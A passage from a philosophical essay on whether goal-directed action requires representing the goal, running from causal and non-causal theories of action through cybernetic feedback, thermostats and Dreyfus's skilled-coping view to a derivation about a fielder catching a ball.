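George Wilson and Scott Sehon also deny that having a purpose consists in having a mental state that causes one's movements. They treat an action's being directed at an end as basic. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, Wilson analyzes "She opened the window with the intention of airing the room" as meaning that she directed her opening of the window at the objective of airing the room. Sehon holds that explanations of actions by their purposes do not reduce to causal explanations or to physical science. He accepts that this leaves the most basic facts about purposes unexplained and that, other things being equal, a theory that derived them from physics would be better, but he argues that every theory leaves some facts unexplained.

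The main obstacle to this view is Davidson's argument that reasons are causes, which philosophers now call Davidson's challenge. Suppose a woman wants both to overhear the neighbours and to get some fresh air, but opens the window only in order to overhear them. A defender of the view must explain what makes the first wish her reason, if not that it alone caused her to act.

Guido Löhrer and Sehon answer with counterfactuals. Mary eats asparagus, knowing that it is both delicious and healthy. If she would still have eaten it had it been tasteless, but not had it been bad for her, then she ate it for her health. They claim that these counterfactuals hold because of the purpose of her action, not because of a causal link between her states of mind and her movements.

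However, this test can give the wrong result. Suppose the woman opens the window only to listen, but if the neighbours had been quiet, she would have noticed the stale air and opened it for that reason. She would then have opened the window even without the quarrel, yet she opened it to listen. A better test would be what she does next, such as whether she would follow the neighbours to another window if they moved to the other side of the house. But a causal theorist will ask why she would follow them, and the obvious answer is that she wants to listen and this want is still causing her to act.

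Wilson and Sehon also have to explain why anyone who acts for a purpose has a related desire and belief. If someone opens a window to air the room, it follows that she wants the room aired and thinks opening the window will help. This is easy to understand if her purpose consists partly of a desire that works together with a belief, but harder if being directed at an end is a basic fact about her action. Most philosophers of action have rejected non-causal theories, mainly because of Davidson's challenge.

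### Davidson's climber

Causal theories have a serious difficulty of their own. Davidson was one of the first to describe it, in 1973:

1. A climber is holding another man on a rope, and he wants to be rid of the weight and the danger.
2. He knows that he could be rid of them by loosening his hold.
3. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his hands loosen.
4. He is now rid of the weight and the danger, as he wanted.
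5. But he never chose to loosen his hold, and he did not do it intentionally.

The climber represents an end state, and his representation causes a movement that brings that state about. He has still not acted, so a represented end that causes a matching movement is not sufficient for action.

The content of the climber's thought affects the result, unlike the words on the folded paper that wedged a window open. His hands loosen because of what he finds himself wanting, and a wish for a cup of tea would not have had the same effect. So a representation can cause movement because of what it stands for without making that movement goal-directed. The thought also has to guide the hands, and the climber's thought only upsets him. The representational requirement survives, since it states only a necessary condition, but its defenders have more to explain.

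Adding an intention does not solve the problem. A waiter intends to startle his boss by knocking over a stack of glasses. The prospect makes him so nervous that he staggers into the stack and knocks it over by accident.

Philosophers call these cases of primary deviance, because the movement is not an action. In secondary deviance the agent does act, but the result comes about in a way he did not plan. Davidson imagined a man who shoots at someone and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired the gun intentionally, but it is doubtful that he killed his victim intentionally.

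Causal theorists have tried to say what causing an action "in the right way" involves. To handle the pigs example, Alfred Mele and Paul Moser require the result to come about roughly as the agent planned. To handle the climber example, Mele suggests that the intention must cause the movement directly. But nerve signals always come between an intention and a movement, so he has to distinguish harmless intermediate steps from ones like the climber's nervousness.

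Others require the movement to be sensitive to what the agent is trying to do. Someone letting go on purpose would open his hands further if the rope were stickier, and would undo a safety latch if he noticed one fastening the rope to his hips. The climber's trembling hands would do neither. This requirement seems closer to the truth, because it doesn't rely on the number of steps between thought and movement to distinguish the climber from a man who lets go deliberately. But philosophers have not agreed on a solution, and Anscombe was among those who thought none was possible.

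### Guidance and Frankfurt's spider

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that, according to causal theories, actions and mere happenings "do not differ essentially in themselves at all" (quoted in *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action*), but only in what came before them. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), he proposed looking instead at the movement while it happens, and at whether "the movements as they occur are under the person's guidance" (quoted in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*). The climber does not guide his hands in this way as they slip.

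Guidance does not require constant effort. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a driver lets his car coast downhill and never touches the controls because he is happy with its speed and direction. The car is still under his guidance, since he is ready to step in.

Frankfurt also argued that an account of action must apply to spiders. A spider that walks across its web is doing something, whereas if someone picks it up and moves it across the web, something is happening to it. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* sets out the argument as follows:

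1. In the lives of spiders there is a contrast between actions and mere happenings.
2. The contrast in human lives is the same one.
3. Spiders do not have intentions or deliberate about what to do.
4. So intention does not explain the contrast in spiders.
5. So intention does not explain it in people either.

The lecturer at first thought the third premise was safe, but later took this back. The second premise is also open to doubt, because people may share one kind of action with spiders and have another kind that depends on intention. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that action does not require intentions or deliberation. A spider could lack both and still represent the place it is walking to, so the argument does not refute the representational requirement.

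Frankfurt left guidance largely unexplained. In one sense, a web guides a spider's steps, and if someone straps you to an exercise bike and turns the wheels, the wheels guide your legs. Frankfurt meant guidance by the agent, but this leaves open what makes guidance the agent's own. Lasting control by an intention is not enough. A woman can use her right arm to guide her paralysed left arm along a chosen path from start to finish, but the left arm's movement is an effect of her action rather than an action itself.

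An agent that guides a movement by correcting it brings the movement closer to something, such as the path the spider needs to take. If the spider represents that path or where it leads, Frankfurt's account includes a represented end after all. If not, some other feature of the spider must determine which changes count as corrections.

### What someone making an omelette has in mind

A woman breaking eggs for an omelette knows that she is making one, although there is no omelette yet. One can argue that she is thinking only of something actual, because the making is already happening. Similarly, someone watching a tree falling is thinking of something unfinished, but he need not be thinking of the tree on the ground.

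But when she breaks the first egg, nothing she has done so far distinguishes making an omelette from making a cake. If the phone rings and she never goes back to the kitchen, no later stage will settle which it was. She knows which finished dish she is working towards, though, and so she reaches next for the frying pan and not the flour. If she burns the eggs, she has made a mistake in the cooking, like the shopper who comes home with margarine. So she is in a state that stands for making an omelette, that can go unfulfilled, and that guides her because of what it stands for. This counts as representing a non-actual state, even if she never pictured an omelette beforehand.

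Followers of Anscombe may reply that a cook's knowledge of what she is doing is not a separate inner state, because it is part of what makes her movements the making of an omelette. But a representation can meet the representational requirement without being separate from the action or coming before it. Some of these followers say something close to this when they explain how someone can still be writing a letter while she stops to cook a snack. They say that she represents herself as writing the letter and that this guides what she does. Anscombe also discussed the problem of wanting something that one does not suppose to exist yet, as when a man wants a wife. For intentional human action, then, Anscombe's view mostly keeps the represented end but places it within the action rather than before it.

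The representation need not be like a sentence. Alison Springle, drawing on Anscombe, proposes that to represent a situation is to be in a position to respond to it with an intentional action that is supposed to fit it. In her example, a raccoon's hunger and its sight of an apple make it ready to eat that apple in a particular way. She describes this readiness as an instruction. Instructions are appropriate or inappropriate rather than true or false. This one is appropriate if eating the apple would nourish the raccoon, and inappropriate if the apple is made of wax. Springle avoids circularity by first defining intentional action as a kind of solution to a creature's practical problems, and then explaining representation in terms of action.

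The raccoon does not need to think that it will be full, but its readiness represents an act of eating that has not happened. Springle's account therefore keeps a weaker form of the requirement. But if representing an end is just being ready to act, it is hardly surprising that every agent represents its ends.

She also holds that deviant cases like the climber's cannot arise, because on her account an intention is an action in readiness, not a separate cause. But the climber is ready to let go, and finding himself ready might unnerve him just as badly. She can reply that he is not exercising this readiness when his hands slip. To defend that reply, she has to say which movements do exercise it, which is much the same problem as saying which movements have the right kind of cause.

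Anscombe's view comes closest to avoiding the requirement in her discussion of animals. When a cat crouches and slinks along with its eye on a bird, we say it is doing this because it is stalking the bird. Anscombe thought we could speak of intention here although the cat can express no thoughts. Besides this wider description, she mentioned only that the cat perceives the bird and what it does if it catches it. The bird already exists, and nothing in her account requires the cat to think of it as caught. But the cat cannot answer the question "Why?", so something else must make it true that it is slinking to catch the bird. One candidate is the way it changes course when the bird hops away. If that is enough, the slinking has a purpose because of how the cat adjusts to the bird, whether or not the cat grasps the order of means and ends.

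## The view that purpose is a pattern of self-correcting behaviour

If a cat's stalking has a purpose just because the cat changes course when the bird hops away, then a machine that changes course in the same way may have a purpose too. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued for something very close to this in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. Arturo Rosenblueth was a physiologist, Norbert Wiener a mathematician and Julian Bigelow an engineer. Wiener and Bigelow had been working on anti-aircraft guns, whose gunners must aim at where an aeroplane will be. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

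### Behaviour corrected by feedback

The three proposed to study any object, alive or not, by looking only at how its surroundings affect it and how it affects them. They ignored what it is made of and how it works inside. As Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, explains, this allowed them to compare animals with machines, since a cat and a torpedo have little in common except how they behave towards what they are chasing. They classified behaviour by dividing it four times:

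| Behaviour | The kind they went on to divide | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| All behaviour | Active: the object supplies the energy, as a running cat does | Passive: the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone |
| Active | Purposeful: the behaviour has a goal | Random |
| Purposeful | With feedback: signals from the goal correct the behaviour on the way, as in a target-seeking torpedo | Without feedback: nothing corrects the behaviour once it has begun, as when a snake strikes at a frog |
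| With feedback | Predictive: a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be | Non-predictive: an amoeba follows a source without anticipating its path |

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For a torpedo, this would be hitting a ship. They admitted their definition of purpose was vague, but thought voluntary movement made the idea of purpose unavoidable. Someone who lifts a glass of water to her mouth chooses that purpose but not the muscle contractions, which follow automatically.

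Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not think that every machine has a purpose of its own. People design clocks for a purpose, and a clock runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards any final condition. People use guns to hit targets, but a gun fires just as well at nothing. A target-seeking torpedo differs because reaching a target is part of how it works.

On this view, purposeful behaviour works by negative feedback, which means that the gap between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does next. Feedback can go wrong. If a machine steering towards a moving light turns too sharply, it overshoots, receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further on the other side, and swings more and more widely until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a very similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain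 involved in movement. When such a patient carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The resemblance is good evidence that people use feedback when they act, but it does not show that having a purpose consists in using feedback.

The paper also avoids the idea that a later event causes an earlier one, which its authors blamed for teleology's bad reputation. Signals from a ship that already exists steer the torpedo. These signals seem to connect its present movement with a future state, which defenders of represented goals claim only a representation can do.

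### A thermostat in numbers

The 1943 paper does not mention thermostats, although Nahas finds them in discussions of purpose by two American writers, Howard Warren and Ralph Barton Perry, in 1916 and 1917. Suppose that a thermostat has a set point of 20 degrees and that its sensor reads 17. With *r* for the set point and *y* for the reading, the error is

*e* = *r* − *y* = 20 − 17 = 3.

The rule is that the heating stays on as long as *e* is greater than zero. As the room warms to 18 and then 19 degrees, the error falls to 2 and then 1. At 20 degrees it is zero, and the heating goes off. If someone then opens a window and the reading drops to 18, the error is 2 and the heating comes on again. (Real thermostats allow a small margin, so that the heating does not keep switching on and off.)

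A thermostat is a clear case of negative feedback, but it does not quite fit the phrase "signals from the goal". A torpedo can pick up signals from a ship because the ship exists. When a thermostat set to 20 degrees reads 17, there is no 20-degree room to send a signal. The sensor responds only to the room as it is, and the 20 comes from the device's setting. To find out what the thermostat's goal is, one therefore has to examine the inside of the device, which the 1943 method leaves out.

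### Richard Taylor's criticisms

The October 1950 issue of Philosophy of Science printed the American philosopher Richard Taylor's criticism of the paper, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder.

*Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) objected that the definitions include too much. Under them, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. The paper it criticises also never defines "correlation", and in the ordinary sense any two things that stand in some mutual relation are correlated. If a clock happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve, its final condition coincides with an event, so stopping then would seem to have been its purpose. Taylor also argued that a roulette wheel, the criticised paper's own example of a machine designed to have no purpose, would acquire one as soon as somebody added a weight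 to it.

He also thought that the definitions leave out too much. King Arthur's knights looked for the Holy Grail, and there may be no such thing for them to be correlated with. Even the torpedo is a less straightforward example than it seems, because its goal is the destruction of the ship, not the ship itself. The torpedo can receive signals from the ship, but not from a destruction that has not yet happened.

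In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener accepted that the weighted roulette wheel is purposeful, said the same of a compass needle, and added a class of passive purposeful behaviour to cover both. They insisted that scientists must be able to recognise a purpose from the act, without speculating about the inner structure of whatever performs it. Their position is consistent, but it makes "purpose" a very weak notion. If a compass needle has a purpose in swinging north, we learn almost nothing about whether someone is acting by learning that her behaviour has a purpose.

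Rosenblueth and Wiener also complained that Taylor had given no account of his own, and he accepted this criticism in his rejoinder. He proposed that an agent behaves purposefully when she desires something in the future, believes that certain behaviour will help bring it about, and behaves in that way. The belief can be tacit. If a man's chair collapses under him, we can say that he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor added that we have to infer other people's purposes from what they do, but nobody needs to watch her own behaviour to know what she is aiming at.

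Taylor's account requires representation, since to desire a future state is to represent it. Rosenblueth and Wiener rejected such accounts mainly because of their rule about method, which is less convincing now that psychologists routinely infer inner states from experiments. But Taylor showed only that a relation to an existing object cannot explain all purposes, not that every purpose involves a desire.

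### Missing goals and multiple goals

In "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959), the American philosopher Israel Scheffler set out two problems for the feedback account. The first is that the goal object may be missing. A cat may crouch in front of an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse, even though no mouse is sending it signals and the cat will not reach any final condition that involves one.

Perry had discussed a similar case in 1918, as Nahas recounts, in which someone hunts for a pin in a room that contains no pins. Perry compared the pin to a key that does not exist but would fit a certain lock if it did. The comparison is helpful because a lock's shape determines which keys would open it, whether or not anyone has made one. If the search is like a lock, then something about the searcher must determine that a pin would end the search and a button would not, and this is what defenders of represented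 goals have claimed.

The other problem Scheffler raises is that a single movement fits many goals. When a cat pounces on a mouse, it also reaches a definite position in relation to the skirting board, the hearth and the front door. Each of these fits the 1943 definition of a goal as well as the mouse does. Similarly, if the torpedo steers by engine noise, its goal might be the ship, the engines or just the noise, and its path is the same in each case.

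A represented goal would solve both problems. The cat could represent a mouse that is not there, and it could represent the mouse rather than the skirting board. Explaining purpose by behaviour alone requires another solution.

### Plasticity and persistence

Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), and Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), stopped treating purposeful behaviour as a relation to a goal object and looked instead at how a system would behave in a range of circumstances. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* follows Nagel in identifying two key features, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic with respect to a state if the system can reach that state by different routes or from different starting points. It is persistent if the system adjusts, within limits, to whatever threatens to prevent that state.

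Nagel's main example was the proportion of water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If it rises, the kidneys remove water faster, and if it falls, they remove less and the muscles release more into the blood.

Braithwaite made plasticity more exact by defining a system's variancy as the range of circumstances in which it would reach a given state *G*. The variancy is tiny for a gust that blows a window open, since a slightly stiffer latch would have kept the window shut. It is much larger for a person who wants fresh air, who could open the door if the window were stuck, or get a key to the skylight from the caretaker if both were stuck.

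This partly solves the problem of missing goals. The cat's variancy for catching a mouse includes many circumstances in which there is a mouse in the hole. Today there is no mouse, so the cat fails, but its behaviour still has the right pattern. The alchemist is harder to explain. Heating lead does not produce gold in any circumstances, so his variancy for making gold is empty, even though that is his goal.

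Plasticity also excludes some of the unwanted goals, such as staying by the skirting board, which the cat leaves if the mouse runs to another hole. But it does not exclude states that come about whenever the cat succeeds, such as there being one mouse fewer in the house. The cat's behaviour is as plastic and persistent with respect to that state as with respect to catching the mouse, although having fewer mice is more likely to be the householder's goal than the cat's. Scheffler added that, once imaginary circumstances count, we can imagine some in which crouching at a mousehole earns a cat a bowl of cream. To exclude these, Braithwaite would have to say which circumstances are relevant, and that is hard to do without first knowing the cat's goal.

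The account also covers things that have no goals. Bedau gives the example of a marble in a bowl. The marble reaches the bottom from any side and rolls back if something knocks it away. Its behaviour is therefore both plastic and persistent, but nobody thinks it has a goal.

Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that independent variables govern the system. Bedau tests several versions of this condition, most of them on pendulums:

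- Perhaps at least two independent variables must affect the system. But if a pendulum hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature, both gravity and temperature affect it.
- Perhaps at least two independent forces must restore the system. But if a pendulum has a steel bob and swings above a magnet, both gravity and magnetism pull it back.
- In reply to Andrew Woodfield, Nagel proposed that the disturbing and restoring variables must be independent apart from any balance that the system itself brings about. In a steam engine, for example, a device called a Watt governor regulates the speed by means of spinning arms. If an engineer disconnects it, the engine can run at any speed whatever the position of the arms. But if someone smashes the bowl, the marble stops returning to the bottom too.

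Making a system's causes more complicated does not give it a goal either. Bedau imagines a pendulum whose length depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it still has no goal.

Bedau himself suggests that a marble in a bowl lacks a goal because its behaviour need not be good for anything. He means good for something with its own interests, such as a person, an animal or a plant. If an animal had a balance organ that worked using a marble in a bowl, the marble would move just as before, but its movement would now help the animal and contribute to a goal.

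This explains the difference between the marble and the organ, but it is less successful at identifying goals. An alchemist may ruin himself in pursuit of gold without benefiting anyone. A woman's habit of opening a window may do her good by keeping mould away, even if she has never thought about mould. A benefit to the user does not give a device a goal either. The Watt governor benefits the people who run the engine, but it may only serve a purpose rather than have one, a distinction Hans Jonas drew.

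Even where a system plainly does have feedback, its end may not be the state to which it returns. Suppose that a heater gives out 500 watts for each degree of error, that the room loses 100 watts for each degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, and that it is 0 degrees outside. With a set point of 20, the temperature *T* settles where the heat gained equals the heat lost:

500(20 − *T*) = 100*T*, so *T* is about 16.7.

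The room returns to 16.7 degrees after any disturbance, so its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to 16.7, not 20. On a colder night, at 6 degrees below zero, it settles at about 15.7. By comparing many such nights, an observer could work out that the heater's output always depends on how far the room's temperature is from 20. The room never reaches 20 in cold weather, so its behaviour can reveal the set point only as a value that explains the pattern.

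### Behaviour that occurs because of its effects

Plasticity and persistence describe what a system would do, but do not explain why it does it. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor addressed this in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), where he held that an explanation is teleological if it says that behaviour occurs because the goal requires it. On this view, the window is opened because the room is in such a state that getting fresh air requires an open window. This is a fact about the room now, so the explanation does not depend on a future cause. Taylor's definition also excludes the skirting board as the cat's goal, since the cat would not have pounced merely because reaching the skirting board required it.

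The physiologist Denis Noble objected in 1967 that whenever a teleological explanation is true, a non-teleological one is available too. If the goal requires an open window when the air is stale, we can say that stale air leads to the window being opened and leave out the goal. Charles Taylor can reply that this loses information about what would happen if conditions changed so that the goal required something else.

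Mistakes are a bigger problem for this view. Someone may open a window to air a room when the air outside is full of smoke, even though her goal requires leaving it shut. To explain this, we have to say she opened it because she thought that was necessary. Charles Taylor accepted that human action depends on how the agent sees the situation. But to see an open window as necessary for fresh air, she must have fresh air in mind.

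Larry Wright offered a simpler formula in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). An agent *S* does *B* for the sake of *G* if and only if

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*, and
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

The "because" in the second condition can hold for different reasons. A person may foresee the effect, an animal may have learned from earlier successes, or natural selection may have favoured ancestors that behaved this way. Scheffler had already suggested something similar for learning. A baby at first cries from discomfort, and later cries to bring its mother, because crying has brought her before.

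Wright's formula handles several difficult cases. The marble's tendency to reach the bottom does not explain why it rolls, since gravity would pull it whatever the result. Cats' hunting tends to leave fewer mice in people's houses, but that effect does not explain why they hunt, so it is not their goal. A cat waiting at an empty mousehole can still have the goal of catching a mouse, because waiting at mouseholes may tend to produce mice. But the formula cannot easily separate effects that have always contributed to the behaviour together, such as catching a mouse and getting meat.

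The alchemist remains a counterexample, because heating lead has no tendency to produce gold. The natural fix, saying that he heats it because he believes it has this tendency, makes the explanation depend on something he represents. Christopher Boorse found a case in which the formula is too broad when Wright applies it to functions. A laboratory hose leaks chlorine, which knocks out the scientist before he can mend it. The leak persists because it releases gas, but releasing gas is not its function.

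The formula implies that the person who opens the window every morning from habit does so for the sake of fresh air if the habit persists because it has freshened the room. This holds whether or not she represents fresh air. A defender of the representational requirement will say that this shows only that her habit has a function. Wright used much the same idea to analyse both functions and goals, so his account offers little help in deciding whether she also has a goal.

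### Woodfield's inner state

Woodfield argued in *Teleology* (1976) that all goal-directed behaviour involves an inner state that has the goal as its object. The central case is a desire joined with a belief about means, as in Davidson's account. Woodfield held that when we speak of the goals of simple animals and homing devices, we extend this idea to inner states that resemble desires.

Woodfield's account solves both of Scheffler's problems. A man can want the Holy Grail whether or not it exists, and he can want to catch a mouse without wanting there to be fewer mice. The account also covers the alchemist. But Woodfield has to say how closely an inner state must resemble a desire, and what makes it directed at one thing rather than another. It is not obvious whether a thermostat's set point counts as such a state.

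### Fields and predictions

Since 2012, the biologist Daniel McShea has proposed, sometimes with the philosopher Gunnar Babcock, that a goal-directed thing sits inside a larger field that directs it. When a bacterium swims towards food, for example, the field is a gradient of food molecules that extends well beyond the bacterium and becomes more concentrated towards the source. If the bacterium strays, it is still in the field, which turns it back towards the food. The field therefore explains why the bacterium's behaviour is plastic and persistent, and the bacterium does not need to represent the food.

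This is a good explanation of how some simple organisms stay on course, but a field does not determine an end by itself. The same chemical may attract one kind of bacterium and repel another. Similarly, if the air in a room is at 17 degrees, the heating comes on when the thermostat is set to 20 but not when it is set to 15. The difference is inside the device. McShea treats a person's wants as large-scale brain states that direct smaller processes within those states. The wants are outside the processes they direct but inside the person, so this version of the theory is compatible with represented goals.

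Daniel Dennett ties beliefs and desires to successful prediction, so he does not need to say where the direction comes from. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he requires the predictions to be reliable in many situations and to assume that the system acts rationally. This gives a plausible reason for excluding the marble, because physics already predicts where it will roll, and saying that it wants to be at the bottom adds nothing. Computer scientists have since used Dennett's idea to measure goal-directedness in software.

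Dennett denies that this makes goals a matter of opinion. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics alone. They would foresee him telephoning an order for shares, but would not notice that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. In Dennett's view, they would miss a real pattern. Braithwaite and Nagel called this pattern plasticity, but Dennett also attributes beliefs to the agent, so he can predict that the alchemist will go on heating lead.

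Dennett's view allows for goals without a separate inner state for each one. He reports that the designer of a chess program criticised a rival program by saying that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description helped predict the rival's play, but the rival contained no such rule, and the tendency arose from the program's parts working together. If getting the queen out early was still a goal of the program, the representational requirement is false. Defenders of the requirement can answer that a useful prediction is only evidence of a goal, since we can predict a clock well by assuming that it wants to tell the right time.

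We can also ascribe beliefs and desires to a simple device in more than one way. Suppose that one thermostat has a set point of 20 degrees and an accurate sensor, while another has a set point of 22 and a sensor that reads 2 degrees too high. In a room at temperature *T*, the error in the second is 22 − (*T* + 2) = 20 − *T*, the same as in the first. We could say that the second device wants 22 degrees and is mistaken about the room, or that it wants 20 and is right. Both descriptions predict the same heating. Dennett accepts that simple thermostats allow many interpretations, and holds that a device with more kinds of contact with its surroundings allows fewer.

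### Whether a set point represents

A thermostat set to 20 degrees specifies a state that may never come about, as on the cold night when the room settles at 16.7. The question is whether the set point also represents that state. If it does, even the vent in the stuffy room meets the representational requirement. Otherwise, the vent either has no goal or is a counterexample to the requirement.

The philosopher William Ramsey proposed a test in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Anyone who calls an inner state a representation must show that it functions as one, and that words such as "cause" or "switch" do not already describe everything it does. His example is the firing pin in a rifle, which responds reliably to the trigger and makes the gun fire. Saying that the pin represents a finger on the trigger explains nothing further.

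The set point arguably represents a temperature because of its role in the feedback loop. A reading of 17 turns the heating off if the set point is 15 and on if it is 20, so the reading alone cannot explain what the heating does. When the reading and the set point differ, the loop changes the room rather than the set point, which gives the set point the same direction of fit as an intention. If the boiler fails, the room stays cold and the setting is unfulfilled. Calling the set point a switch leaves out which temperature would count as success.

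The opposite answer starts from how an old-fashioned thermostat works. A strip made of two metals bends as the temperature changes. When the strip is cool, it touches an electrical contact and the heating comes on. Turning the dial up moves the contact, so the strip has to get warmer before it bends away. The positions of the strip and the contact explain everything the device does. The contact works by its position, just as a folded note that wedges a window open works by its thickness. We can say that the contact's position stands for 20 degrees, but this explains why someone turned the dial, not how the device works.

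Springs make this answer more convincing. A spring pulls with a force proportional to *x*₀ − *x*, where *x*₀ is its natural length and *x* its present length. The heater's output, proportional to 20 − *T*, has the same form. If someone keeps the spring stretched permanently, it never returns to its natural length, but nobody thinks it represents that length. So a quantity can specify a state that never occurs, and govern movement towards that state, without representing it. The spring also has the direction of fit that seemed to make the set point like an intention.

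One remaining difference is that a person can change the set point without rebuilding the thermostat. That makes the set point a convenient control, but not yet a representation. It would have a better claim to being one if the device used the value in other ways. Suppose a digital controller stores the number 20 and a record of how fast the room warms. At night the room is at 17 degrees, and with the heating on it warms by 2 degrees an hour. To reach 20 by seven in the morning, the controller calculates that it needs an hour and a half and turns the heating on at half past five. If the window is open, it calculates whether closing the window or running the boiler would get the room to 20 sooner.

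The stored number in the digital controller does more than act as a switch. The controller uses it in a calculation about a room that is not yet warm, and the calculation succeeds because the number stands for a temperature and the record for a rate of warming. Ramsey accepts that a model inside a system can represent in this way when the system uses it in place of the thing modelled. The plain thermostat fails his test, but there is a good case that the digital controller passes it, even if the two keep the room at the same temperature on many nights. Anyone who thinks the plain thermostat has a goal of its own should therefore reject the representational requirement, and anyone who accepts the requirement should say that the plain thermostat has only a function.

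## The view that skilled and simple action needs no represented goal

A controller that calculates when to turn on the heating plausibly represents its target temperature. But people and other organisms do many things without calculating. A pianist plays the right keys while thinking about the tune, and a bacterium, which has no brain, swims towards sugar. Some philosophers and scientists hold that such behaviour is goal-directed action even though nothing in the agent represents the goal. If they are right about even one case, goal-directed action does not require representing the goal.

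### Finding the right distance from a painting

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his argument for this view on skill, drawing on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. One of Merleau-Ponty's examples is a visitor to an art gallery. She sees only patches of paint if she stands too close to a picture and loses the detail if she stands too far away, so she shifts about until it looks right, usually without thinking about it. In *Intelligence without representation*, Dreyfus (2002) says that people in such situations feel a tension when they are away from the best position, and that moving towards it relieves the tension. The visitor senses only whether she is getting nearer to the best distance, without knowing what that distance is.

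Dreyfus thought expert tennis is similar. A beginner tries to follow a rule, such as keeping the racket perpendicular to the court. An expert feels her arm drawn into a position that completes a pattern formed by the court, her opponent and the approaching ball. He argued that she cannot have represented that position beforehand, because she does not know exactly what she does when she returns a ball. Merleau-Ponty compared this to a soap bubble, which becomes round because each bit of soap responds to the forces next to it. The round shape plays no part in causing the result.

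Dreyfus himself asked how anyone could be led reliably to a place that nothing has specified. He used the example of the children's game in which one player calls "hot" or "cold" while another searches. The searcher does not know where the object is, but the caller must. His solution came from the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who described brain activity as moving over a landscape of hills and valleys that past experience has shaped. The activity tends to run downhill, and the slope at each point gives the direction of the valley floor without giving its location.

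A small calculation makes the idea more exact. Let *d* be the visitor's distance from the picture in metres and *C* a measure of how well she sees it, with

*C* = 10 − (*d* − 3)²,

so that she sees it best from 3 metres. The slope of *C* at any distance is 2(3 − *d*). Suppose she moves by a quarter of the slope each time, which is (3 − *d*)/2. Starting from 1 metre, she moves to 2 metres, then 2.5, then 2.75. Now imagine a visitor who has the figure of 3 metres in mind and halves the remaining distance with each step. She would stop at exactly the same places. But the visitor who follows the slope needs only to notice whether the picture looks better a little further back. The difference would appear if the gallery hung a larger picture that people see best from 5 metres. She would carry on to 5 metres, and the visitor with the fixed figure would stop at 3.

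So someone can reliably reach a position without representing it, but she may still represent a goal. If a friend asked the visitor why she stepped back, she would probably say "To see it better." On that description, her goal is a better view, which she happens to get at 3 metres. Dreyfus could reply that she thinks of this answer only when someone asks.

Dreyfus's own account of learning makes that reply less convincing. It has five stages, from novice to expert. A competent driver leaving a motorway has to decide whether he is going too fast. A proficient driver sees at once that he is, but has to decide whether to brake. An expert sees both what he needs to achieve and how to achieve it, and simply slows down. So the goal is still present at the expert stage, in how the road looks to the driver. Dreyfus denied that this is a representation, because the driver does not add a thought to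 what he sees, but a representation need not be an added thought. If the road looks like one to slow down on, the driver's perception already concerns a lower speed than his current one.

Dreyfus also had to explain why a tennis stroke is an action but a soap bubble becoming round is not. He answered that the player can stop her stroke if she wants to, whereas she could not stop her arm if an electrode in her brain were moving it. This may well distinguish a stroke from a spasm, but it does not determine what the stroke is for, since she could also stop a practice swing, which has a different purpose.

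### Searle's reply

John Searle thought his colleague Dreyfus had drawn a conclusion about the mind from how skill feels. In *The Phenomenological Illusion*, Searle (2005) compares walking to a door absent-mindedly with walking to it while concentrating on every step. The two feel different, but the walker succeeds or fails under the same conditions. Dreyfus preferred to speak of a tennis player's "conditions of improvement", since she senses only that her stroke is getting better or worse. Searle answers that people can also succeed or fail at improving. He counts anything that sets conditions of success as a representation, whether or not it resembles a sentence or a picture.

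Searle is right that a representation could guide someone without her feeling it. But his definition makes the requirement too easy to meet. A jammed vent can fail to cool a room without having an inner state that stands for a cool room. Searle would answer that the vent's standard of success comes from us, whereas the player's is her own. Even so, having her own standard does not show that an inner state guides her arm because of what it stands for.

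Kelly (2005), in *Closing the Gap*, finds a further difficulty. Searle also held that a person can unconsciously represent only what she could in principle become conscious of. If a player could never become conscious of the ideal angle for her racket, Searle cannot say that she represents it. Kelly was writing mainly about perception, and his remedy was to distinguish what a mental state represents from everything else that must be true for it to succeed. In tennis, this would mean that the player represents returning the ball but not the angle of the racket, which only has to be right for her to return it.

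People sharing a lift may be a better example for Dreyfus than a tennis player, who knows that she is trying to return the ball. Webber's *Doing Without Representation* describes how people in a lift shuffle apart to a distance that depends on their culture, without planning to or knowing what the distance is. They may be surprised to learn that they have spaced themselves out. But the more this surprises them, the less reason we have to call the spacing their purpose rather than a function of their shuffling.

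### Running to catch a ball

A fielder in baseball has to reach the place where a high ball will come down, so she would seem to need a prediction of where that is. In fact there is a way of getting there without one. Let *α* be the angle at which she looks up at the ball. The tangent of *α* is the ball's height above her eyes divided by its horizontal distance from her. Suppose that the ball stays in the air for *T* seconds and approaches at a horizontal speed *v*. Ignoring air resistance, its height after *t* seconds is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If she is already standing where it will land, its distance from her is *v*(*T* − *t*), so

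tan *α* = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / *v*(*T* − *t*) = *gt*/2*v*.

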